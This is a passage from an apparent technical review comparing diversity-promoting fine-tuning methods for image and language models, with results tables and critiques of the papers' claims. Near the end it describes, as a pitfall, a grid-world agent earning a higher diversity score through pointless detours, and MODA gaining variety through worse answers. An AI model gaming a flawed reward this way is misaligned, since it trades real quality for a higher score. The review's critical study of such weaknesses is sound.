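These results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, a reward that predicts which images people prefer. Nabla-GFlowNet trains the generator to sample from the pretrained distribution reweighted by reward. Recall measures how much of the pretrained model's range the new images still cover.

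| Method | Reward | DreamSim variety | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.20 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.29 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.56 | 0.42 | 44.2 | 0.30 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.30 |

DRIFT achieves a much higher reward than the KL and GFlowNet methods. Its outputs are also more varied, by more than a third on DreamSim, the measure it trains on, and by about 30% on a similar measure based on CLIP, another image network. The three methods score about the same on the Vendi score and recall. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT outperforms both on all of these measures, though recall is only 0.17.

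Liu and colleagues report 4% to 81% more diversity at equal reward, but those percentages match plain averages over the compared methods, whose rewards were not equal. Their plots of reward against diversity during training are better evidence, and show that DRIFT keeps more diversity than GRPO with a KL penalty at the same reward. They also claim that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but their proof has the same gap as DRIVE's.

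### MODA: numbered roles for a language model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines a group reward with mode codes. Its method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MODA), gives a language model an instruction ranging from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first. The model answers the same prompt in all six roles, and training rewards the answers as follows.

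1. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
2. The program compares the score with a threshold based on five answers from the original model.
3. An answer that passes earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five, using vectors that represent the text's meaning.
4. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

Using the nearest answer prevents one outlier from making five near-copies look varied. Unlike DIAYN, MODA has no model that predicts the code, so the same role may produce different behaviour on different prompts. Leaving out the role gives an ordinary single answer.

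When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The next table shows the effect of changing parts of the method. Accuracy is the average over seven general benchmarks, using prompts that include a role, and variety is the average distance between answers to open-ended questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Variety |
|---|---|---|
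| Roles in the prompt, no training | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum of both, diversity weight 10, no threshold | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Full reward, one role for all answers | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Full MODA | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The quality threshold matters, but the separate roles add much less, since a model trained with one role was nearly as varied. Most of the gain in this comparison therefore came from rewarding differences within a group, which doesn't require codes.

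### What GRPO does to a group reward

DRIFT and MODA both use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this step weakens rewards for variety. Suppose a group has two attempts, and each earns 1 for being good plus 1 if the two differ. Two different good attempts earn 2 each, while two identical good attempts earn 1 each. In both cases, every attempt's reward equals the group average, so subtracting the average leaves an advantage of zero and training can't favour the varied pair.

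An unusual answer also raises the rewards of the other answers in its group, which lowers its own advantage under GRPO. In larger groups, part of the signal remains. A bonus for average distance keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight, but stays below half at any group size.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for how much it changes the group's average reward. They tested it on survey questions, where a model's answers should be as divided as people's opinions. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

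For DRIFT, a larger λ could make up for most of the lost weight if groups have more than two images. The exact fractions don't apply to MODA, whose answers come from different roles and whose bonus depends on the nearest answer.

### Samples and measures of difference

Scoring whole sets avoids this distortion but can require many samples, which Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, say makes the original set method hard to scale to language models. They reuse each answer in many sets. For example, eight answers can form 70 different sets of four. An answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it. On maths tests, their method raised the share of problems solved within several attempts by up to 20%.

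| Method | Sampling cost | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Polychromic PPO | 136 trajectories per update, with simulator resets | Sets of rooms visited |
| Poly-EPO | Several answers per problem, reused in many sets | A language model groups answers by strategy |
| DRIFT | Twice as many images as it trains on, 28% more training time | DreamSim distance |
| MODA | Six answers per prompt, plus five from the original model beforehand | Distance between text vectors |

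The resets are a serious obstacle for a real robot, which can't easily return to the middle of a movement eight times. Hamid and colleagues also warn that a good measure of difference is hard to design for continuous control.

A poor measure of diversity rewards superficial variety. Suppose four grid-world runs take the same 30-step route. Each run earns a return of 0.85, but the set scores 0. If two of them make a pointless ten-step detour into a side room, the average return falls to 0.825 and the set's score rises to 0.41, although the agent has learned no useful alternative.

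MODA shows signs of a similar problem when the model reasons before answering. Variety on open-ended questions rose from 0.136 to 0.909, close to the 0.993 of the version that ignored quality. But quality on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so some of the added variety may have come from worse answers. *SPIRAL* (2026) trains on sets without a separate measure of diversity, so there is no need to choose one. However, some set scores, such as one that requires only one success per set, don't reward keeping a second route once the first always works.

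### Old modes and new ones

A KL penalty and Nabla-GFlowNet only reweight the pretrained distribution, so they can preserve its modes but can't add a mode that had zero probability. Set scores and group bonuses don't refer to the pretrained distribution and reward a new behaviour as much as an old one, so they can increase variety without keeping the old behaviours. DRIFT's images, for example, were more varied than GRPO's but still covered less than a third of the pretrained model's range.

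Polychromic PPO has the best chance of developing new modes, because a failed attempt can gain probability if it makes the set it belongs to more varied. The policy still has to produce the behaviour by chance before training can make it more likely. The triangles that were absent from the pretraining data are consistent with this explanation, although the pretrained model might have produced some of them on rare occasions.

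*Forty Shades of Blue* describes MODA's diversity as limited by what the initial model can produce. The rise from 18 to 40 shades doesn't show whether any were new to the model, because the original might have named more of them in 10,000 attempts than it did in 100.
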